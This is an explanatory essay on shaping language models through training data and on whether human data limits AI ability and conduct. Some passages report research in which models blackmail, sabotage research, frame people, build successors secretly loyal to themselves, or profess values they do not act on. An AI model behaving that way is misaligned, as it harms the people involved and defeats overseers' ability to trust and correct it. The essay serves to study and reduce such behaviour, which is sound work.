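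For a language model, knowing bad behaviour and acting on it both come down to conditional probabilities. If 3% of the recorded replies to a comment are abusive, a good simulator gives abuse a probability of 3% when a member of the public is replying, and a good assistant gives it a probability near zero when the assistant is replying. One model can do both because these are probabilities under different conditions. In practice, training that lowers one tends to lower the other, and a user can bring the abuse back by changing the context.

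### Removing the bad text

The obvious remedy is to delete the abuse before training. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured what this costs. They trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections from two public text collections. For the toxicity experiments, a classifier gave every document a score from 0 to 1 for insults, threats, profanity and the like, and the researchers removed all documents above some cutoff. They then trained each model further on a range of tasks and compared the results with those of a model that had seen everything. For web text, general question-answering changed as follows:

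| Documents removed | Text left | Change in question-answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Only the least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | +1.7% |

The models trained on the most heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising toxicity, even after further training on labelled examples. For the model that recognised it best, developers had removed the documents that were least toxic rather than the most toxic.

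Longpre and colleagues concede that some of the loss in question-answering may come from having less text. Less text can't explain all of the loss, because a separate filter for poor-quality writing removed more than half of the text and still raised the score by 0.7%.

The loss of recognition was fairly small. In one experiment, the researchers removed all the books from the second collection. Books made up about 7% of it and contained some of its best-edited prose as well as much of its profanity and sex. Toxic output fell by 6.2% and recognition by 1.3%. A developer who only wants a polite assistant might accept that result, but the developer of a social simulator has more to lose, because the deleted text records how people behave when they are being unpleasant.

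Filtering training data makes more sense when the aim is for a model not to know something. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) cites studies in which rigorous filtering left models deeply ignorant of chosen technical topics. An assistant doesn't need to know how to make a pathogen more infectious, so its developers can remove both the knowledge and the disposition to act on it. But it does need to know what fraud looks like, if only to warn a user who is about to fall for it.

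### Labelling it

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, kept the bad text and labelled it. A classifier scored every sentence in the training data for toxicity. The researchers then put a "good" marker in front of each sentence that passed and a "bad" marker in front of each one that failed. The model learned to predict the text together with its markers. To generate text with the finished model, the researchers gave it the good marker first.

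Suppose that 1,000 replies to a comment include 30 abusive ones. The classifier marks 27 of these bad and misses 3, and it also wrongly marks 10 of the 970 civil replies bad. The frequencies in the data are then:

after the good marker: 3 ÷ (3 + 960) = 0.3% abusive

after the bad marker: 27 ÷ (27 + 10) = 73% abusive

A model that matches these frequencies is abusive 0.3% of the time when the software supplies the good marker. If the model produces the marker too, it writes the bad one 3.7% of the time, and its overall rate of abuse is 0.963 × 0.3% + 0.037 × 73%, or 3%, the same as in the records. In principle, the same model could therefore serve as a polite assistant when the software supplies the good marker and as a faithful simulator when it produces the marker itself. Deleting the 37 replies marked bad would also reduce abuse to 0.3%, but the model would have learned from only three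 abusive replies and could no longer be made to reproduce the 3% rate.

The real models were tiny, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens of text. An ordinary model's writing had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, about thirteen times the labelled model's 0.0011. The labelled model was also slightly better at guessing the last word of a passage. Korbak and colleagues also tested filtering, which often reduced bad output nearly as much as labelling did. But in two of their three tasks, avoiding personal information and writing tidy computer code, filtering moved the model's general output further from that of the much more capable GPT-3 than any other method did.

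Labelling worked best when it began at the start of training. Models that saw the markers only in the last half or tenth of the data leaked more personal information and wrote more toxic text than a model that saw them throughout. The researchers also had another language model search for prompts that would make each model misbehave. In the personal-information task, the model trained with markers throughout leaked as much after ten rounds of this search as a model given markers late did after one.

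But the attacks did work, and they were still becoming more effective when the experiment ended. The good marker is only one part of the context, and a provocative enough prompt can outweigh it. Text written after the good marker was also less varied than ordinary text. That hardly matters in an assistant, but a simulator that always used the good marker would make its residents too alike.

### Adding more of it

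If knowing about abuse helps a model avoid it, a developer might want to add abusive text to its training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained a series of models, each with about a billion parameters, on roughly 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus posts from the 4chan board that Kilcher had used for GPT-4chan. They kept the amount of clean text fixed and varied the posts' share of the data from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points.

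They expected that more examples would give toxicity a more distinct place in the model's internal activity. A model has to represent far more features than its activations have dimensions, so features share directions. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where each v is a direction of length 1. Suppose that the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for medical language. Pushing the activations 10 units away from toxicity then also moves them 8 units along the medical direction, and the model's medical writing suffers. With an overlap of 0.3, they move only 3 units. In a toy model with 12 patterns to represent in four dimensions, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. In the billion-parameter models, simple classifiers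 that read the internal activity were about one percentage point better on average at detecting toxicity when the training data included 4chan, and a few parts of the network became much better detectors than the rest.

The researchers then steered the models away from toxicity by shifting the activity of the 30 best detectors as the models wrote. They scored the results from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts. The last column shows the average penalty for errors in predicting ordinary text. A rise means that steering has damaged the model's general ability.

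| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was much less toxic than the clean model, with almost the same loss of general ability. The advantage is less clear with heavier steering. Strong steering of the clean model and medium steering of the 4chan model reduced general ability by similar amounts. At those settings, the 4chan model did far better on ToxiGen but slightly worse on the other test.

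The benefit peaked when 4chan made up 10% of the data. Beyond that, toxicity under steering rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's. The researchers found a similar pattern with a common form of post-training that teaches a model to prefer the better of two answers. The ToxiGen score fell from 38.9 with no 4chan to 27.5 at 10% and 26.9 at 15%, then rose to 29.3 at 20%. Training on good answers alone made little difference, with a best score of 37.5 against 39.3 for the clean model. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right proportion by experiment, since 10% may be specific to models this small.

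Kilcher added the posts at the end of training and did nothing afterwards to suppress what GPT-4chan had learned. Li and colleagues mixed them in from the start, then steered or post-trained the result, and the toxic data helped only when combined with that later step. Li and colleagues also warn that leaving out unpleasant data when building role-playing characters or simulated people could have unintended consequences.

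### Turning a trait up or down

Steering isn't limited to toxicity. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) introduced a way to find the direction for almost any character trait from a description in words. Software has the model answer questions with the trait and without it, then subtracts the average activations:

v = average with the trait − average without it

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that steering by αv strengthens the trait when α is positive and suppresses it when α is negative. *Persona vectors* concentrates on evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up), and includes examples of steering bringing out each one. These traits are in the model even if a user never sees them, and α controls how far they affect its behaviour.

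Suppressing a trait in a finished model can make the model worse at other tasks, according to VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic*. Developers can instead steer the model towards the bad trait while it trains. Suppose a model has a sycophancy level of 1, but would fit its training examples best at 5 because some of them contain flattery. Ordinary training would change the model's parameters until the level reached 5. If steering supplies the missing 4 units, the parameters do not have to change to raise the level. When training ends, the developer switches the steering off, and the model returns to about 1. VentureBeat reports that this method preserves general ability better than suppressing the trait afterwards.

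People who build simulations could use persona vectors to give each resident of a simulated town a different amount of disagreeableness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes later work that found ten of these vectors, one for each end of the five personality dimensions psychologists commonly use, and combined them by simple arithmetic. But the disagreeableness vector captures what the model writes when someone asks it to be disagreeable, which may be closer to a rude sitcom character than to a difficult neighbour.

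### Good examples

Tice and colleagues tested whether AI assistants misbehave partly because so much science fiction and AI safety research describes AI systems misbehaving. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. They told each model that it was an AI assistant, described situations to it, and had it choose between two actions. In one situation, the assistant is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the assistant's own.

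| Text about AI | Bad choices, main questions | Bad choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% extra, AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% extra, AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The improvement was as large on the held-out questions as on the main ones, even though the researchers had language models write thousands of documents about situations like each of the main questions and none for the held-out questions. This suggests that the improvement didn't come only from practice on similar situations. Adding good examples also worked much better than filtering out bad ones. Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers a harmful option and rejects it, so a model trained on them still learns what the harmful option is.

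The effect persisted after post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on the good examples made the bad choice 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. Even the model trained on extra stories of bad AI did better than the ordinary one after post-training, which resembles what Li and colleagues found with 4chan. The good examples also worked when the researchers added them only in the last 1% of the base model's training. Scores on general benchmarks fell by two to four percentage points.

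The models were small, and they only had to pick one of two described actions, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task. Tice and colleagues also always asked about an AI assistant, so their results don't show whether the models began to portray people as nicer too, which would make them worse simulators.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what reduced misconduct in the company's commercial models. The researchers used invented situations in which an AI can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22% of trials on average. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well, which reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant's responses in the training data also included reasoning about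 its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

A different kind of conversation, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, did equally well with a small fraction of the text. The most important step in producing these conversations was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the written principles Anthropic trains it on. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than showing it the action. Their results fit that conclusion, but the rewritten answers may also have been better in other ways.

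Low scores for misbehaviour can also be misleading, because training on situations that closely resemble the test lowers the score without making the model much safer elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than later models trained on more varied material.

### Reciting the rules and breaking them

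A model can also know good behaviour without acting on it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can follow a charter that shares the work out fairly or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 example decisions in which the fair crew was also the cheapest, so the examples fitted either motive. When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

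They then repeated the fine-tuning after replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with decisions that put profit above the charter. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still recited the charter and claimed to prefer following rules to making a profit about as often as before, so an interviewer could not have told the two versions apart by asking about their values.

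The model also did poorly on rules that appeared in the documents but never in the example decisions. It followed them 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never been given the charter.

At Anthropic, by contrast, Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through later training with rewards. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. Baines and colleagues tested later training that pushes the other way, even slightly. They also report that OpenAI researchers found in March 2026 that the effects of such documents tend to disappear when a model is later trained to reason. Kutasov and colleagues accept that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

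The charter experiments used an artificial task, and the researchers ran most of them only once. AI companies may also have better methods than the public ones. Still, a developer can't assume that a model that correctly describes good conduct will follow it, especially if nobody has checked the later training data for examples that reward different conduct.

### A simulator apart from the assistant

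Every method so far tries to make one model both knowledgeable and well behaved. A developer who needs a faithful simulation could instead train a simulator on unfiltered records and judge it only by how closely it matches people. The developer would give a separate assistant the full range of post-training and judge it only by how it behaves. None of these experiments tested such a pair, but they suggest it might work better than a single model because training the assistant to behave well would not narrow the range of behaviour in the simulation.

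An official redesigning a welfare application form might ask the assistant which of two drafts would attract more false claims. The assistant sends both drafts to the simulator, which plays 1,000 applicants for each, some of whom lie about their income. The software counts the false claims for each draft and returns the totals. The assistant can then explain the result without writing or reading a false claim itself.

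The assistant would still need to know something about bad behaviour. If its developers had filtered out everything about fraud, it might not notice that the simulated applicants were lying implausibly, or that the official was really asking how to cheat.

The separation is weakest when the two systems share parameters. A company might save money by running one model with two sets of instructions, but then only the instructions would keep users from reaching the simulated fraudsters. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse in their test situations when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Its good conduct depended partly on playing that one character, and a simulator has to play thousands of others. Two models that start as copies of the same base model are safer, because nobody can switch one into the other with a prompt, but both still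 contain the bad characters that the base model learned.

Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a compromise called modular pretraining, which confines potentially harmful knowledge to particular modules inside a model that a developer can switch on or off. This should work better for a subject such as virology than for deceit. Deceit turns up in novels, news reports, court records and family arguments, so a module containing all of it might have to contain much of what the model knows about people.

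Releasing the simulator's parameters would undo most of the protection. Anyone who had them could supply the bad marker, switch on every module, set α to any value or train the model further, and the developer couldn't take the copies back. Keeping the simulator on the developer's servers prevents this and lets the developer limit what it returns, for example to counts instead of conversations. Even counts would help a swindler find out which of two letters fools more pensioners, so the developer would also have to monitor what customers ask. Keeping the simulator private also makes it harder for outside researchers to check whether the simulated people resemble real ones.

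The simulator's output could also end up in the assistant's training data. A simulated town of 1,000 residents who each write 100 messages a day produces 100,000 messages a day, and if the town matches the comment section with 3% abuse, 3,000 of them are abusive. A developer who fine-tuned on 8,192 of these messages without checking them would include about 246 abusive ones, more than the 164 examples that overturned the charter. The comparison is loose, because those 164 examples showed the clerk itself making the wrong decision, while the abuse would come from simulated members of the public. Vetter and colleagues' results suggest that villainous text harms an assistant more when it is written in an assistant's voice. But simulated advisers, officials and customer-service staff would sound much like an assistant, and some of them would give dishonest advice.

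Labelling would help here too. Korbak and colleagues needed a classifier to identify bad sentences, and it made mistakes. Simulation software can mark every line from a simulated person as it is written, without a classifier. Developers can later leave the marked text out of training or train on it with the markers in place. This protects the assistant only while the markers stay with the text, and they are easily lost when somebody copies a simulated conversation onto a public website.

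## Is human data a ceiling on what a machine can do?

A model that perfectly matches its records is abusive as often as the people in them, and wrong as often too. If 60% of the recorded answers to a question are wrong, so are 60% of the answers drawn at random from the model. This is the simplest argument that human data limits a model's ability, and it is correct about answers drawn this way. But the records as a whole may contain more ability than any one person in them has, and developers can train a model to do more than imitate.

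### The case for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025) make the best-known recent version of the argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. David Silver led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that earned a reward. They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but doubt that it can produce superhuman ones in many important subjects. They argue that developers have nearly used up the high-quality human data that could still improve a strong system, and that the most valuable new knowledge, such as new theorems, isn't in the data because nobody has discovered it yet.

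Silver and Sutton also see a ceiling in the usual kind of post-training, where people judge a model's answers. Suppose a model proposes an odd exercise plan that would work better than the standard ones. An expert who rates plans by reading them may mark it down, and training would then make the model less likely to propose such plans. If the reward were instead based on users' resting heart rates some months later, the odd plan would score higher. They call this a grounded reward because it measures an action's effects rather than someone's prediction of them.

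In an example from "Welcome to the Era of Experience", a model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem as the work of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved from each way of thinking to the next by testing their ideas against the world. A machine that learns only from what people have written can't run those tests.

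In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton goes further. He says that a language model learns what a person did in a situation, with the implicit suggestion that it should do the same. He argues that the model has no goal outside the text, so nothing makes one reply right and another wrong, and that it can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel replies that imitation gives a model reasonable first attempts, and that rewards can then build on the ones that succeed. He points to models that have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answers that mathematics is different, because a proof is a definite goal and a computer can work out the consequences of each step, whereas the physical world has to be learned by acting in it.

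Sutton and Patel disagree less than their tone suggests. Both expect most future learning to come from experience. Patel thinks a language model is a good place to start. Sutton says that starting from human knowledge needn't be bad, but in practice it always has been, because researchers get locked into it.

### Averaging out mistakes

The easiest way to exceed the ceiling is to lower the model's sampling temperature. Suppose that in some chess position, players choose the best move 40% of the time and each of six blunders 10% of the time. At a temperature of 1, a model that imitates them perfectly also chooses the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5, squaring the probabilities and renormalising raises this to 0.16 ÷ 0.22, or 73%. Near zero, the model almost always plays the best move. Lowering the temperature works like a vote among the players, which the best move wins because it is the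 most common choice, even though most players chose something else.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines transcendence as a model outperforming everyone who supplied its data. The paper proves that a perfect imitator can't do this at a temperature of 1 if every player is equally likely to have supplied any given move. The imitator's play is then an average of the players', which can't be better than the best player's. If three players find the best move 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, the imitator finds it 40% of the time, less often than the strongest player.

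They tested the effect of temperature with small models trained on games from the chess site Lichess, given as strings of text with no board and no statement of the rules. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300 and a third from those up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths, and a game counted as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

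At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at about 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. The third didn't exceed the rating of the best players in its data. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the third model's data having less varied moves in common positions than the other two sets. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that 1500 players don't differ from 2000 players in the same way. The networks' size may also have mattered, since both successful models levelled off at about the same rating.

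The gain came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, the lowest temperature raised the share of moves that Stockfish rated best from 22.6% to 29.6%. It raised the chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Avoiding a few disastrous moves is enough to make a weak player much stronger. The researchers stress that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

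The vote works only if people make different mistakes. Suppose that the 60% of players who miss the best move all fall for the same trap:

| Temperature | Best move, six different blunders | Best move, one shared blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

A low temperature makes the model worse than the people it learned from when many of them make the same mistake. The popular myths in *TruthfulQA* are mistakes of this kind. At a low temperature, an imitator would repeat the most common myth more reliably, and it would also reproduce a prejudice that most people share.

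### Knowledge that no one person has

A model can also outperform everyone in its records because different people know different things. Imagine a lawyer who answers 90% of legal questions correctly but only 20% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer with the opposite strengths. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds, each scores 55%. If each of them writes 90% of the recorded answers in their own field, a model that matches the records scores

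0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83%

on both kinds of question, and it does so at a temperature of 1. The proof about averages doesn't apply, because the two people are no longer equally likely to have supplied any given answer. The advantage depends on people mostly writing about what they know. If the lawyer and the cryptographer wrote equally often about both subjects, the model would score 55%, and if each wrote 90% of the answers in the other's field, it would score 27%.

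Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* with a large set of facts about fictional people and places, which no model could have been trained on before. They simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest, then trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on paragraphs the experts wrote. In one version, 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors. The model answered over 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but close to 20% at a temperature of 1. In another version, where the experts specialised, the model came close to a perfect score even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they kept mostly to their own subjects.

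Joining facts that no single expert had put together was much harder for a model. Suppose that one expert knows which company employs Ada, and another knows where that company has its headquarters. Neither can say which city Ada's employer is based in. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter Llama model on the separate facts, along with 80,000 examples that each joined facts known to one expert. The model learned the separate facts almost perfectly, but answered only 34% of the questions that combined two experts' knowledge, against 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. The figure rose to over 60% when the model could write down the intermediate step before answering.

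Writing out intermediate steps therefore mattered more than having all the facts. It also turns the problem back into the easier one, since each step is a fact that some expert knows. But the answers were always implied by facts already in the records, and Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

### Predicting people and being one

Predicting what people write may take more ability than those people had. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gives the example of a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by those primes. Whoever wrote the page could pick 89 and 97, multiply them and write down 8,633. A model reading from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. As Yudkowsky says, doing this for large primes is far beyond any language model, but the example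 shows that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it.

Ordinary text has the same property. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, which the scientists may not have foreseen. An author may spend days on a page, but the model has to predict each word immediately. So a model can keep lowering its training penalty after it reaches the level of the people who wrote the text. This also partly answers Sutton, because predicting a results section well requires predicting something about the world as well as about scientists.

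The argument's weakness is that rewarding an ability doesn't guarantee that any real network acquires it, as readers pointed out in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. Some also rejected Yudkowsky's claim that prediction is a harder task than being a human, because the tasks people face can also demand more than human ability. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the related point that people are predictors too, of what they will sense next. Knowing that something is "just a predictor" is therefore little help in judging how capable it is.

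Even a predictor far more capable than people would write like them when asked to continue their text. If it could predict that a student was about to make an algebra mistake, it would write the mistake. A developer who wants the right answer has to change the context or the training.

### Learning from results

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero. Earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned from human games. AlphaGo Zero was given only the rules and learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves, so human games could not have been a ceiling on its play. In each position it searched ahead, and training adjusted its network to prefer the moves the search favoured and to predict who would win. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

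Most subjects don't have rules that settle who won and an opponent that improves at the same rate as the learner. Mathematics comes close, because software can check a formal proof. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, which first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. Human proofs made up about a thousandth of the proofs it learned from. AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

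Developers now train language models in a similar way. The model writes several solutions to a problem, software marks each final answer right or wrong, and training makes the reasoning in the correct attempts more likely. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or reward training for short. It has made models much better at mathematics and programming, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches them anything.

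### Does reward training add ability?

The sceptical case rests on counting how many problems a model can solve in k attempts, a measure called pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose that a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and that reward training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero:

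| Model | Average success, 1 attempt | Average success, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 11% | 99.7% |
| After reward training | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is four times as good on a single attempt, but the base model can solve twice as many problems with enough tries.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models from several families with their reward-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

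A model given hundreds of tries can hit the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it could solve in a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt was properly reasoned. Lucky guesses are also very unlikely in programming, where a solution has to pass a series of tests. The researchers concluded that reward training makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach, but narrows the range it can find. Training a model on a stronger model's written solutions did add new ability. They limit their conclusion about reward training to current methods, and hope that better exploration or longer interaction with an environment will do more.

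If training draws eight attempts at problem B, with its success rate of 2%, there is a 15% chance that at least one succeeds. At a success rate of one in 10,000, the chance is below 0.1%, so training almost never has a success to strengthen. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model gets no signal from the problems at the edge of its ability, which it most needs to learn from. It proposes a curriculum, in which tasks are ordered so that earlier ones prepare the model for later ones.

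Reward training in stages can teach a model to solve problems it had consistently failed. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model with four billion parameters scored 0% on a family of artificial puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. After the staged training, it solved all 100 puzzles in the test set. If it had earlier failed all 128 attempts at each of those puzzles, or 12,800 in total, its average success rate on them was probably below one in 4,000. Almost any skill would count as already in the model if solutions this rare were counted that way.

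*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Reward training improves small skills that the model can already practise with some success, and these combine into chains of reasoning that it could not complete before. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it solves the problem about 60% of the time. The model has gained a useful ability to solve the problem by becoming more reliable at steps it could already sometimes do.

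The usual reinforcement learning methods limit exploration by keeping a model close to the base model. This makes training stable but discourages the model from trying anything the base model would hardly ever write. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) reports that models trained with more exploration solved some problems that the base models failed to solve after many attempts.

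The latest evidence doesn't settle the matter. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small model got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. Before that training, the model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts, but it already solved them in 23.5% of single attempts, so they were never at the edge of its ability. Much of the early improvement on its tests came from putting answers in the required format. A further 2,000 steps of training raised its score from 30% to about 41% correct, which the paper describes as a modest gain in reasoning.

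Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the words responsible for the gains from reward training. On 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, this training had raised a small model's score from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the base model, the version before reward training, write the solutions, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed. This affected only about 4% of tokens and brought the score to 18.4%. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, raised its score to 13.2%.

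Both sides can use this result. The base model wrote 96% of each solution, so most of the mathematics was already in it. But a single early word can redirect everything after it, and the trained model chose those words. Zhang, Lu and colleagues also tried making the base model favour its own most probable solutions, which resembles lowering the temperature for a whole answer at once. That helped a little on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on the AIME, so reward training must have done something different on the hard problems.

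On balance, reward training mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it already finds occasionally, but it can build new abilities when someone arranges the tasks so that partial successes lead to complete ones. The dispute is only about whether a trained model exceeds its base model, and most of the test problems are ones people solve. A model could exceed every individual in the records without exceeding its base model's abilities, and one that gained many new abilities could still be worse than a good student.

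### Games, mathematics and everything else

In games, human data does not limit what a machine can do. Silver and Sutton note that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, discovered new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. But they concede that the success of such systems in games, which have fixed rules and a clear score, did not carry over to open-ended real-world problems.

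In mathematics, an Olympiad medal shows that a model can match very able students on problems the setters have already solved. Unsolved problems are a stronger test, because a model can't copy their solutions from the records. If the model writes its proof in a formal language, software can check every step, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what the developers claim and that nobody had proved it before.

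A new proof that passes these checks shows that a model can exceed the ability of the people whose work it learned from, at least in that area of mathematics. It doesn't show how the model did so, or that the same is possible for questions without a proof checker. For example, no software can verify a forecast of a bank run before the depositors have acted.

### When doing better is an error

Park wants the people in a simulated society to be as human as possible, so one who does better than the real person is as inaccurate as one who does worse. The chess model that learned from players rated up to 1000 plays nearly 500 points above that level at its lowest temperature. A teacher who used it to find out how beginners lose would see too few blunders.

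The AlphaGo Zero experiment shows that one system can play Go better than another while playing less like a human. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professional players' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero could beat it within a day of training.

The methods that take a model past human ability can all distort a simulated public. Sampling at a low temperature removes people's occasional mistakes. A model that combines everyone's knowledge may give a simulated retired bus driver a good understanding of pension law, unless it also learns what bus drivers tend not to know. Reward training on mathematics and programming does nothing to preserve muddled reasoning, and a simulated depositor who reasons too clearly about a bank's accounts might stay calm when real depositors would panic.

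A weaker model isn't the solution, because it may not make the same mistakes as people. Yudkowsky compares a good predictor to an actress who knows somebody so well that she can play their errors without being prone to them herself. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues calibrated their chess ratings using Maia, a set of programs that work in a rather similar way. Each program learned to imitate players in a particular rating band, such as 1100 to 1200 or 1900 to 2000.

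Learning from results can help a simulator too, as long as it is rewarded for closely matching what real people went on to do. Suppose 12% of applicants misread a question on a benefit form. A simulator rewarded for matching the applicants would learn to misread it 12% of the time, and the department would know which question to rewrite. If the simulator were rewarded for correct answers instead, it would learn to fill in the form perfectly, and the department would leave the question as it is.

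## Is human data a ceiling on how well a machine can behave?

A chess model can outplay everyone it learned from, because at a low temperature the players' different blunders cancel out. If moral failings cancelled out too, a machine trained on imperfect people could behave better than any of them by doing what most of them do. This works for some failings, but not for those that most people share. These include some of the worst in the records, such as slavery, which many societies accepted for centuries.

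### Private vices and shared prejudices

Imagine a town where every landlord has a private dislike. One won't let to musicians, another won't let to dog owners, and so on, so that each of these groups meets a refusal from about 10% of landlords. In addition, 45% refuse people on benefits and 60% refuse people with foreign names. A model that imitates the town's landlords perfectly would refuse applicants at these rates:

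| Applicants | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musicians | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| People on benefits | 45% | 40% | 0% |
| People with foreign names | 60% | 69% | 100% |

At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares the probabilities, so odds of 6 to 4 become 36 to 16, or 69%. A prejudice shrinks if fewer than half of the landlords hold it and grows if more than half do. The software therefore treats musicians more fairly than the town's landlords do, but treats people with foreign names less fairly.

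The Marquis de Condorcet described the same dividing line for juries in 1785. If 101 jurors judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time when each juror is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time when each is right 40% of the time.

Chess players are usually on the good side of this line because they seldom teach each other to blunder, and a losing move still loses when it is popular. But people do teach each other prejudices. They sometimes profit from these prejudices or punish neighbours who don't share them, and they have no equivalent of a game's result to show them that they were wrong.

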